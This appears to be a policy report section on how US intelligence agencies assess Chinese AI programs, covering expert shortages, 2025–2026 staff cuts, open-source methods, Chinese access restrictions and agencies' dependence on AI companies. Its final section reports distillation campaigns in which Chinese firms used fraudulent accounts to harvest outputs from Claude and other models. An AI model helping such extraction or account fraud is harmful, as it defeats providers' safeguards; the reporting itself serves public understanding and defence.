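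In May 2024, two intelligence veterans described a shortage of business expertise. Casey Blackburn, who led ODNI's office for economic security and emerging technology, said the community was "very short" of business acumen, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Beth Sanner, a former senior CIA official, said of people who understand mergers and acquisitions, "We literally do not have the talent pool." Such people would have been useful in DeepSeek's case, since someone who knew how hedge funds work might have asked why High-Flyer needed 10,000 advanced chips. Both remarks come from a discussion of technological surprise, but neither is evidence of how many people in the agencies understand machine learning.

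The closest thing to a direct statement comes from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. In *Meeting the China Challenge*, Stromecki (2023) wrote that the agencies must hire or train experts who understand emerging technologies and can assess what they mean for Chinese innovation. Stromecki also advised them to bring in outsiders to make up for "a shortfall in internal expertise", but gave no figures.

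Even the government would find it hard to make a reliable count. CSIS's *To Compete, Invest in People* points out that the American defence establishment has no common definition of its technical workforce, so one agency might count everyone with a computer science degree while another counts only people who write code. The CIA and the NSA also keep their total staff numbers secret. Apart from the CNAS report, all these reviews and statements predate the DeepSeek shock. If an agency hired fifty machine learning researchers in 2025, the public record would probably not show it.

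### Why such people are hard to hire and keep

Pay is the obvious cause. In October 2020, a subcommittee of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile* that the agencies could not compete with private pay in AI and probably never would. In 2025, the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 a year, while Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers typically started at around $300,000, excluding shares. But Congress gave agency heads the power in 2017 to raise minimum pay for scientific and technical jobs, and other rules allow higher pay for temporary experts. The subcommittee said the agencies were not making enough use of their special hiring powers.

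NSCAI thought a bigger obstacle than pay was the belief, too often correct, that technical people in government can't do meaningful work with modern tools. This is plausible, because many researchers care a lot about what they work on. But the source NSCAI cites is a set of conversations its staff had with two Pentagon technology groups in May 2019. Pay at AI companies has risen so much since then that someone who would have accepted a pay cut of $50,000 in 2019 might not accept the cut of several hundred thousand dollars they would face now.

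The government also loses willing candidates because of how it hires. *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, from rebuilding.tech, reports that human resources staff with no background in the subject evaluate candidates for 90 percent of open federal positions. These reviewers may not recognize that a candidate's experience with distributed training is what the job requires. AI researchers are also unlikely to search for the obscure job titles agencies use, such as "IT Specialist" for a technical AI policy role. The wait for a security clearance then gives companies more time to make a better offer.

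Citizenship rules shrink the pool further. Intelligence employees must be American citizens, and the House subcommittee cites National Science Foundation figures showing that more than half of the people with doctorates in computer science and mathematics occupations were born abroad. Many immigrants become citizens, so the rule excludes fewer than half of these people. But it does exclude some of the most useful ones, such as a Chinese citizen in California who studied with DeepSeek's engineers and knows which of them are good.

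The subcommittee found that agencies had designed their recruitment for people who would stay for a whole career, whereas technical workers change jobs often to keep their skills current. Promotion can also be a problem for specialists who join. Without a specialist career track, an analyst who is an expert in training models may have to stop doing technical work to get promoted. NSCAI recommended separate tracks for managers and specialists.

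Skills in this field also go out of date quickly. A researcher who left an AI company for the CIA in mid-2023 would probably have had no direct experience of the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1 eighteen months later. They could read about the method but wouldn't know what usually goes wrong with it. Analysts in 2024 often couldn't even use current products at work. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American policy group SCSP and the Australian policy group ASPI, reports that managers had banned or severely limited generative AI, partly because they doubted that it added much to expert analysts' work.

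Agencies risk losing staff they send away for training. Sanner recalled refusing an employee's request to take a graduate business degree at an Ivy League university, and admitted that the agency could not have kept the employee from leaving for the private sector anyway. An agency would also be unable to keep an analyst from leaving after a year at an AI company.

### The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

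While officials were describing these shortages, the Trump administration was reducing the agencies' staff. ODNI lost the largest share. Under Gabbard, it planned to shrink from about 2,000 people to about 1,300, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026). Banco (2026), in *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director*, reported for Reuters that she had cut its workforce by about 40 percent by June 2026. Bill Pulte, a housing regulator who became acting director that month, made further cuts and in late July announced a 30 percent reduction. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, notes that Pulte didn't disclose how many people this affected. If ODNI started with 2,000 people and the 30 percent applied to those still there after Gabbard's cuts, about 840 remained.

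Many of these people still work in intelligence. ODNI borrows much of its staff from other agencies, and a source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July that more officers had been sent back to their home agencies in the latest cuts than had been fired. When a CIA specialist returns to the CIA, the intelligence community keeps that person's expertise, but ODNI has one fewer person to coordinate a joint estimate. A source told CBS News that the first 51 people Pulte removed had no tasks or had outdated ones.

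Clayton has since begun to reverse some of the cuts. In November, NBC News reported that he was asking some former staff to return (quoted in Political Wire, *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*, 2026) and was concentrating on the officers ODNI had sent back to their agencies (quoted in Lynch, *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*, 2026).

The cuts did reach analysis. Banco reports that Gabbard's cuts included firing two CIA officers who served on the National Intelligence Council, and that the CIA had stopped contributing to some of the council's assessments because of its quarrel with ODNI. According to CBS News, Gabbard's plan also closed the Strategic Futures Group and the External Research Council, which ODNI accused of partisanship. None of these reports mentions AI specialists. But losing CIA contributions could harm an estimate of Chinese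 AI more than losing any one specialist, since the CIA has human sources and a large analytical staff.

The cuts were proportionally much smaller at the larger agencies. Officials believed the CIA had about 22,000 employees in early 2025, and the administration planned to cut 1,200 over several years, mostly by not replacing people who left. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a former official estimated in August 2026 that perhaps more than 1,000 had gone, which would be about 5 percent of the workforce. The CIA was also hiring, and said it had recently taken on its largest class of operations officers in two decades. Operations officers recruit spies, so these hires may lead to better sources inside Chinese laboratories, but not to more people who can interpret what those sources report.

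The NSA had orders to cut 8 percent of its civilian staff, or 1,500 to 2,000 positions, according to The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles*. It reached the goal of 2,000 by December 2025, according to Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). These figures imply a civilian workforce of up to 25,000, which is consistent with a Maryland state document that puts the NSA's total civilian and military workforce at about 39,000.

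Neither report breaks down the NSA's losses by skill, though its civilian workforce ranges from administrators to people who carry out cyber operations. Technical staff may have been more likely to leave, because the administration offered employees paid resignation, which is most attractive to people who can quickly get a better job. No published figures confirm this inference, and the government may not know whether it is true. *Civilian Workforce* (2026), by the congressional audit office GAO, found that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and the DIA, cut its civilian staff by about 10 percent in 2025 without consistently analysing the effects.

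### How Britain recruited researchers

In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a taskforce on frontier AI with a budget of £100 million. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth wrote in his first progress report that the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI. The taskforce became the body now called the AI Security Institute. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

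It did this without matching company pay. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff between about £65,000 and £145,000, and at the top of the range roughly half was a special allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. The maximum, about $190,000, was slightly below the ceiling of the ordinary American federal pay scale. This gives some support to NSCAI's view that interesting work and good tools can make up for lower pay, although AI salaries are also lower in London than in San Francisco.

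The institute's researchers publish papers, discuss their work with former colleagues and test new models from the leading companies, so their skills stay current and their next employer can see their work. A GCHQ analyst can do much less of this. GCHQ and MI6 also require British citizenship, while ordinary civil service jobs are open to many foreign nationals. The institute's staff total is also limited evidence, because it includes engineers and specialists in subjects such as biology and doesn't show how many people have trained a large model. Britain has shown that a government can attract machine learning researchers to open work, but it has published nothing that shows whether its spy agencies can attract them to secret work.

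### Can AI tools stand in for experts?

If agencies can't hire enough experts, they might be able to use AI models to do some of the experts' work. Managers are keener on this idea than they were in 2024. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a reorganisation of the NSA that includes a new AI centre, due to be fully operational in January 2027. The CIA has restructured its technology offices so that, according to its director, John Ratcliffe, it can deliver the best AI tools to its staff.

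For some tasks, there is a strong case that current AI models can supply some of the research literacy an untrained analyst lacks. They can translate Chinese technical papers, extract the figures and work through the training-compute calculation for V3. They would probably also stop the analyst from counting all of V3's parameters by mistake. They work best where someone can check the answer, as with arithmetic or a translated sentence.

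Much of an expert's value lies in judgments that nobody can check at the time, such as which of fifty new methods will matter in a year. An agency could test a model on such judgments before relying on it. For example, it could collect a hundred pairs of research proposals, ask experts which proposal in each pair is better, and then ask the model the same question.

A model that guessed every time would agree with the experts on 50 percent of the pairs on average, but with only a hundred pairs it would often score anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, so a score of 60 percent would be hard to tell from guessing. The agency would also need to know how often the experts agreed with one another, because a score of 75 percent would be excellent if they agreed on 75 percent of the pairs and poor if they agreed on nearly all of them.

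Even a high score would show only that the model's answers matched those of experts, who can be wrong. But without such a test, an agency would have little reason to trust a model's assessment of whether a Chinese laboratory's new method is a breakthrough. An analyst without research literacy would struggle to tell a good answer from a confident guess.

AI tools could reduce the number of experts an agency needs. One person with experience training models could review the work of twenty analysts who use AI for reading and arithmetic, and spend most of the day on the few questions where the AI is unreliable. The agency would still have to recruit that person and keep their skills up to date.

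## How much can open sources tell about a foreign AI program?

Open sources are more useful for assessing AI programs than nuclear or missile programs, because most AI developers want attention. A weapons laboratory's only customer is the state, which wants the work kept secret, but a Chinese AI company has to attract users, investors and engineers, so it publishes research papers, price lists, job advertisements and often the model weights. William Hannas, a former CIA officer who built a program there to track Chinese technology transfers, told a House panel that monitoring foreign science is "inherently an open source exercise," The Washington Times (2023) reported. However, companies don't disclose smuggled chips, and few describe their unreleased models or the army's use of their products.

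### What each source shows, and how it misleads

Research papers and published code are the richest source. They describe methods and model sizes, and often show which chips a laboratory depends on. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that a survey of Chinese language models found 17 using Nvidia chips and only three built with Chinese-made ones. One of the three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have had far less computing power than good practice called for. But companies choose what to publish, and one with restricted chips has a good reason to leave out the hardware.

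Counting papers is less useful than reading them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, warned that claims of a Chinese lead in elite AI research tended to rest on journal articles. AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences, where Americans had more papers and more citations.

Patent applications usually become public about 18 months after filing, and by then a laboratory may have replaced its models several times. Patents are therefore better for identifying who works on what than for measuring the current gap between programs. The number of patents is also a weak guide to economic strength. Ding cites research in which patenting rates tracked later productivity changes less well than did measures of how widely information about new products and processes had spread.

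Job advertisements can reveal plans before there is a product. If a laboratory that has always used Nvidia chips starts looking for engineers who can program Huawei's chips, it is probably preparing to switch, or at least testing the idea. But recruiters exaggerate. DeepSeek's claim to have tens of thousands of chips appeared in its job advertisements, where it had reason to impress applicants.

Procurement notices, in which public bodies invite bids or announce a winner, are among the best open evidence of military and police use of AI. They often name the buyer, the price and the specifications. A notice from an army unit seeking a DeepSeek-based planning tool is good evidence that someone in the unit wanted one, but not that the tool arrived or worked. Public bodies are also least likely to publish notices for their most sensitive purchases.

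Official budgets have a similar gap, because they leave out privately funded work. Researchers at CSET track the published budgets of more than two dozen high-level Chinese government bodies, including some that fund science and recruit talent. That method would have missed DeepSeek, which High-Flyer funded.

Company filings show who owns a firm and, if it sells shares to the public, what it spends. They may soon reveal more about DeepSeek, which reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026. Both investors are listed, so they have to publish accounts. Filings are much less useful against someone who is trying to hide, since a shell company can file all the required papers.

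Local government policies, such as Hangzhou's computing vouchers, show where public money is going and which industries officials favour. They also give companies a reason to call themselves AI companies, so a list of subsidised firms will include some that do little AI. An agency that relied only on commercial databases could miss many companies that do work on AI. In 2021, CSET and the company Amplyfi used machine learning to search Chinese-language web pages for companies active in AI. Two high-quality commercial datasets had not labelled most of the companies this search found as AI firms.

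Satellite images are good for finding things with a distinctive shape. In a 2017 test by the NGA, a computer and a team of people each found 90 percent of the Chinese surface-to-air missile sites in a set of commercial images. The computer took 42 minutes, and the people took 80 times as long (Merchant 2023, *Congress to the intel community*). An AI data centre is harder to identify because it looks much like any other large data centre from above.

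An image can help analysts estimate the maximum number of AI chips at a site. For example, the transformers and cooling equipment might suggest that the site can draw 100 megawatts. An advanced chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the site could run about 70,000 chips at most. It may hold far fewer, since the building could be half empty or full of ordinary servers.

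### From one news item to a cautious inference

In June 2025, the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) published the addresses, computing capacity and main backers of 207 Chinese AI data centres. One of them, in Hainan, is about 30 yards under water. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this centre supported DeepSeek-based assistants that could handle about 7,000 conversations per second. An analyst can judge how impressive that is by estimating how many chips it would take.

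The first problem is that "7,000 conversations per second" could mean two things. If the centre completes 7,000 replies per second and a typical reply is 500 tokens long, it produces 3.5 million tokens per second. If it can instead serve 7,000 people at once, at 20 tokens per second each, it produces only 140,000.

The phrase "DeepSeek-based" is also vague, because DeepSeek has published models of different sizes that need different amounts of computation. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter. The full-size V3 and R1 models have 37 billion active parameters, so they need about 74 billion operations per token. Some of DeepSeek's small models have about 7 billion parameters and need about 14 billion operations per token.

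The last step is to divide by the speed of a chip. Generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does, so the analyst might assume that an H800 manages a tenth of its rated 16-bit speed, or about 10¹⁴ operations per second. For 7,000 full-size replies per second, the sum is:

3.5 million × 74 billion ÷ 10¹⁴ ≈ 2,600 chips

| Meaning of the claim | Full-size model | Small model |
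|---|---|---|
| 7,000 replies completed every second | 2,600 chips | 490 chips |
| 7,000 people chatting at once | 100 chips | 20 chips |

The highest figure is more than the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3's official training run, and the lowest is few enough chips to fit in three ordinary AI servers. The assumptions about reply length and efficiency could each be wrong by a factor of two or more, and the centre may use Chinese chips that run at a different speed.

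Strider also found that the project's main backers had ties to military, defence and government bodies. These ties are a reason to investigate further, but they don't show that the armed forces use the centre. Strider sells this kind of research, so it gains when companies worry about their Chinese connections.

A careful analyst might write, "The centre very likely runs DeepSeek-based services. It may have anything from a few dozen chips to a few thousand, and we have seen no evidence that anyone trains models there. We have low confidence in the size estimate because it rests on one undefined performance figure." The analyst could then look for procurement notices for the servers, or for photographs of the underwater capsules that would show roughly how many servers fit inside.

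### Breakthroughs or adoption?

Analysts can read every source correctly and still collect the wrong evidence. Ding mainly argued to the Senate committee that assessments of China paid too much attention to who makes a breakthrough first (innovation) and too little to how widely a country's businesses then adopt it (diffusion). Ding pointed out that the committee's 2022 report on protecting American innovation used the words "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times and never mentioned "diffusion" or "adoption". Ding thought analysts had made the same mistake about the Soviet Union by treating its scientific achievements as a sign of lasting economic strength.

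Ding split the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries, into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China's average rank on innovation was 13.8, close to the American 11.9, but on diffusion it was 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. China also trailed on other measures of diffusion. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Twenty-nine Chinese universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones.

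Ding limited the claim to long-run economic growth and accepted that innovation might matter more for military power. That limit is important if officials fear a model that can find unknown flaws in software. One team with such a model could do the damage, so it makes little difference how many Chinese factories use AI.

In the same testimony, Ding repeated a judgment, made with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, that Chinese language models trailed foreign competitors by "years, not months." Sixteen months later DeepSeek released R1, and technical readers estimated that the company was six to ten months behind. This shows that slow adoption across an economy is a poor guide to what its best laboratory can do, though it doesn't refute the argument about diffusion.

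The diffusion figures are also old, mostly from 2017 to 2021, before Chinese companies could download a strong model for free. In 2023, Ding thought Chinese developers still had trouble making language models cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses. Open-weight models have probably reduced that problem since, but it is unclear by how much.

American agencies now mention AI adoption in their threat assessment, and the 2026 edition says China is driving it at scale. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise argues that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry. But the public threat assessment gives no measure of adoption, so readers can't tell whether the agencies have counted users or only read Beijing's plans.

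### Why agencies rank secrets higher

Most of the 18 American intelligence agencies have an open-source program. The best known is the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which grew out of a service that monitored and translated foreign broadcasts. Three people familiar with it told Merchant that its budget had been cut several years in a row before 2022. Usher, Kurata and colleagues wrote in *Intelligence Innovation* (2024), an SCSP report, that the intelligence community had many times more imagery analysts than open-source analysts.

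Prestige is part of the reason. Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Merchant that people at places like the CIA were there for "the excitement of stealing critical secrets," and that the culture had to change. Hannas said that some intelligence reports on technology came almost entirely from open sources, with occasional classified snippets added to justify budgets. If so, readers may be crediting secret collection for information that was publicly available.

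Analysts do much of their work on classified networks, where they often can't easily reach the open internet. To read a new DeepSeek paper and try its code, an analyst may have to move to another machine and find an approved way to bring the results back. Usher and colleagues add that security rules and slow contracting keep open-source units from getting much private data. Cheng (2020), in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, complained that China scholars outside government, in turn, could neither use nor correct the government's open-source material, because it was available only on government-approved computers.

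Agencies also have too few people who can read the material. Someone reading a Chinese paper on training methods needs to know both Chinese and machine learning. Machine translation makes the language less of an obstacle, but it doesn't help the reader choose which of a thousand papers to open. Hannas said he had sometimes counted only a handful of people in the agencies seriously examining Chinese technology. That was one former officer's count in 2023, and the agencies didn't respond to The Washington Times's requests for comment.

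Privacy rules restrict agencies' use of commercial data in particular. A dataset of engineers' career histories would be a good way to follow people who move between American and Chinese laboratories, but it would also contain records on many Americans. Agencies have to follow special procedures before they can keep or search information about Americans, even when any company could buy the same file. These rules cause delay, but they also protect people who have done nothing wrong.

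Secret intelligence is also valuable. American agencies correctly warned that Vladimir Putin intended to invade Ukraine, which would have been hard to establish from satellite photographs of troops alone. On AI, too, spies and intercepts are likely to be most useful for learning about intentions, hidden chips and unreleased models.

Carmen Medina, a retired CIA deputy director of intelligence, suggested to Merchant that a group of open-source analysts compete for several years against colleagues with top-secret clearances. She expected the open-source group to do about as well on most days. AI would be a good subject for such a contest, because both teams could forecast the next Chinese model's test scores and check their forecasts within months. The public record doesn't show whether any agency has tried it.

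### What happened with COVID-19

The early weeks of COVID-19 provide some evidence of how much secret collection helps answer a scientific question. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee reviewed classified reporting from December 2019 and January 2020. Merchant reports that they found little sign that the agencies' most advanced collection systems had produced information useful to policymakers. Officials had relied on public reports, diplomatic cables and analysis by medical experts.

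Adam Schiff, the House Intelligence Committee's chairman, writes in the foreword to its report that on 31 December 2019 an analyst at the National Center for Medical Intelligence, a small unit in the Defense Department, put a notice from a public disease-alert service into an open-source tracking tool. On 24 January the centre judged that the new coronavirus had "a roughly even chance" of becoming a pandemic within four months. A few medical specialists using mostly public information had made a useful forecast five days before the intelligence community issued its first formal order for all agencies to step up collection.

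Secret collection may have added little because it started late, not because there was nothing to find. The same dates support this explanation, which would weaken the case for open sources. Chinese officials were concealing information that a well-placed source might have supplied. The House Intelligence Committee (2022) therefore recommended both improving open-source tools and redirecting secret collection faster.

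When an AI laboratory publishes its work, agencies can learn about it from open sources, as they could with the outbreak. After DeepSeek released V2, someone who could understand the accompanying paper was more useful to an agency than a spy. But the virus soon spread to countries where any laboratory could examine it, whereas a company can keep a model on its own computers indefinitely.

### How China monitors foreign science

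China prioritizes open sources in its intelligence work. Hannas and Chang (2019) describe a program to acquire foreign technology that began shortly after the People's Republic was founded in 1949 and now includes round-the-clock monitoring of scientific literature. In a 2021 study for CSET, they estimated that about 100,000 people worked in scientific and technical intelligence in China, including collectors, analysts and field operatives. The system has had a legal basis since 1958 and supported China's development of nuclear weapons.

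Beijing directs the system, but separate organisations at every level of government do the work. They employ specialists in all the relevant sciences, publish more than a dozen professional journals, measure their results and stay in close contact with the people who use their findings. Hannas and Chang think language may affect attitudes. The Chinese word *qingbao* covers both "information" and "intelligence", so an official who uses it has less reason to think that a report must contain secrets.

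Hannas told Congress that this network was "light-years ahead" of the American effort, but the staff numbers are hard to compare. The 100,000 Chinese staff cover all of science, and no public figure shows how many follow AI. Their system also transfers foreign technology as well as tracking it. Hannas and Chang noted that American monitors would have to follow those transfers too, which narrows the difference in workload. The two researchers also wanted the United States to build its own center, so they had a reason to stress China's strengths.

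The size of China's monitoring system does not show that its judgments are accurate. OpenAI described its GPT-3 model in a public paper in 2020, which Chinese monitors could read like anyone else. Three years later, Ding still thought Chinese developers were far behind, partly because they lacked chips and good Chinese-language data, which better monitoring would not have supplied.

The leading American companies have since become much harder to monitor. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method. Chinese monitors can still read safety reports, prices, job advertisements, court records and planning documents for data centres, and they can learn from a model's answers if they get access to it. They can't inspect its weights or test models the company hasn't released. American analysts have an advantage because they can download and run China's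 best-known open-weight models.

### Chinese sources are becoming harder to reach

That advantage depends on Chinese companies and officials continuing to allow access. Usher and colleagues describe China as collecting openly available American data while restricting access to its own. In 2023, the academic database CNKI suspended many foreign subscribers' access to dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. A dissertation can reveal what a young engineer worked on before joining a laboratory. The financial data company Wind also stopped giving some overseas customers details of who owned and controlled Chinese firms, which help investigators trace shell companies. These limits probably hurt universities and think tanks most, since spy agencies have other ways of getting into a database.

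Meeting the engineers has also become harder. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. New rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people thought to endanger China's "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Later that month, officials extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short holidays, according to another Bloomberg report relayed by 吳 (2026) in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*.

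InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, links China's travel restrictions to official alarm at the American company Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI firm. Beijing later forced Meta to undo the purchase. The restrictions don't ban all travel, but fewer trips mean fewer conversations at conferences, where an engineer might mention failed experiments that never appear in a paper.

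On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, as well as access to models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The strictest rules would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on key national data and from agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

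The exemption preserves what analysts already have, and no rule could recall weights that people have downloaded. Access to new models is less certain, because companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries prepare the final rules. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that the two companies had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. That suggests Beijing doesn't intend to stop open releases now, though it also means that two of the best-known developers have gone through an official process to make them.

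Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not settled how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open-source development and, in his next point, for security and controllability. The same month, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If officials start using registration to decide which models may leave the country, the models that appear online will be the ones they were willing to release. An analyst who treated those models as China's best would then underestimate its laboratories, and the error would grow as the rules got stricter.

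## How far do agencies depend on AI companies for what they know?

Engineers at Chinese laboratories use American models, sometimes to help train their own, and every request leaves a record on an American company's servers. Those records can contain better evidence about an unreleased Chinese model than any published paper. Agencies depend heavily on the companies for this evidence, but much less for tracing smuggled chips or learning what Beijing intends.

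### What the companies can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company found MiniMax, a Chinese AI firm, collecting Claude's answers on a large scale to train a model it hadn't yet released. The requests focused on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An analyst who saw these records at the time could have told officials what MiniMax wanted its next model to be good at.

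The same monitoring picks up other misuse, such as hackers planning attacks, which may tell an agency how a foreign group uses AI.

Companies also know how hard a technical step is, because their staff have tried it. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House China committee that Moonshot had built one of its models to run with only four bits per number, which saves memory but can make a model worse. American laboratories are working on similar formats, and one of their engineers could judge in an afternoon whether Moonshot's results were surprising. An analyst who doesn't know any of these engineers might need weeks.

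Nvidia knows who buys its chips, but it can lose track of them once a distributor resells them. According to Quartz (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Nvidia's sales records might identify the first buyer of such servers, but probably not the company that ended up with them.

### How the information reaches government

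Most of this information reaches agencies because a company chose to share it. Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as network addresses common to a group of suspicious accounts, with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Companies also write to congressional committees, brief officials and publish reports. Helen Toner, who runs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, complained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that companies decide when and in what form the government learns how fast AI is advancing. She was talking about American models, but analysts also need that information to judge how far behind China is.

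The law limits how intelligence agencies may approach American firms, so the agencies can't simply demand more information. In June 2026, NSPM-11 directed government agencies to develop partnerships with companies to protect advanced models from copying, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

Agencies can also learn from research firms. SemiAnalysis estimates chip stocks, Strider maps data centres, and IDC measures chip sales. Chan used IDC's figures to show that Chinese-made chips had 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent before 2023. A subscription costs far less than a satellite, and analysts can quote the firm's findings in an unclassified paper.

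Firms that sell estimates about AI companies are not always independent of the companies they study, since market researchers often ask sellers for their shipment figures. Other people also repeat these firms' estimates, as happened with SemiAnalysis's count of DeepSeek's chips. If an agency bought such an estimate and then heard it again in a company briefing, the briefing would not be independent confirmation. Intelligence agencies rarely disclose their subscriptions, so outsiders can't tell how much agencies rely on these firms.

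### From OpenAI's memo to a federal warning

Distillation has ordinary uses. Google makes its small, cheap Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about competitors who collect the outputs of a company's models against its terms of service, often through false accounts, and train rival models on them. Toner stresses that distillation can't copy a whole model. It mainly produces training data, which lets a developer shorten or skip some of the work.

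In a memo to the House China committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract its models' abilities through distillation. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) summarises the memo's other claims, which were that some university laboratories were involved and that the distillers had also begun using OpenAI's models to filter data and imitate human feedback. Google published a report on distillation the same day. On 23 February, Anthropic published the most detailed account, in which it attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies.

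| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Officials soon took up the accusation. John Moolenaar, the House China committee's chairman, responded to OpenAI's memo by saying Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek," the Taipei Times (2026) reported. In April, Kratsios wrote to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic then told two senators in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic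 says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists the American models each one targeted. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

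Two House committees went further on 20 November with a joint report, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report is mainly about American businesses that use Chinese open-weight models, but one of its five findings is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

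### How much did the government find out for itself?

| Document (2026) | Main claim about distillation | Evidence described in public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI memo, February | DeepSeek and others extracted its models' abilities | OpenAI's view of its own service |
| Anthropic report, February | Three companies ran large campaigns | Anthropic's records, with some corroboration from other companies |
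| Anthropic letter, June | Alibaba ran a larger one | Anthropic's count of exchanges and accounts |
| NSA, FBI and CISA advisory, September | Six companies rely on distillation, and Beijing probably knows | Industry disclosures and DeepSeek's own technical report, possibly with secret collection |
| House joint report, November | Much of China's apparent progress rests on it | AI developers, classified briefings and the September advisory |

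Parts of the advisory closely match what Anthropic had published seven months earlier. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours and that DeepSeek asked models to write out their reasoning. Both details were in Anthropic's report. The agencies also cited industry disclosures about networks of fake accounts.

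Other parts of the agencies' findings go beyond what one company could see. The agencies matched particular American models to particular Chinese ones, but Anthropic's records show only which answers a laboratory took, not which model it then trained on them. The agencies also described how StepFun's employees shared pools of accounts. Such details might come from spies or intercepts, from several companies' combined records, or from a comparison of release dates. CyberScoop, SecureWorld and The Next Web don't identify the source in their reports.

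The judgment about Beijing's role is more clearly the agencies' own. Anthropic told Fox News in February that it had no evidence of direct coordination by the Chinese government. The agencies wrote in their September advisory that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness." If they used "likely" as the intelligence community's analytic standards define it, they put the probability at 55 to 80 percent. SecureWorld points out that the advisory offers this as an inference and presents no direct evidence of state direction. China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the accusations against Moonshot and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

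The dates are a problem for the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. According to SecureWorld, the models that DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1 include GPT-5 and Grok 4. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 a month later, and neither American model existed until the middle of 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek updated during 2025. Even so, only older models on the list, such as the GPT-4 variants, could have contributed to the cost of the original V3.

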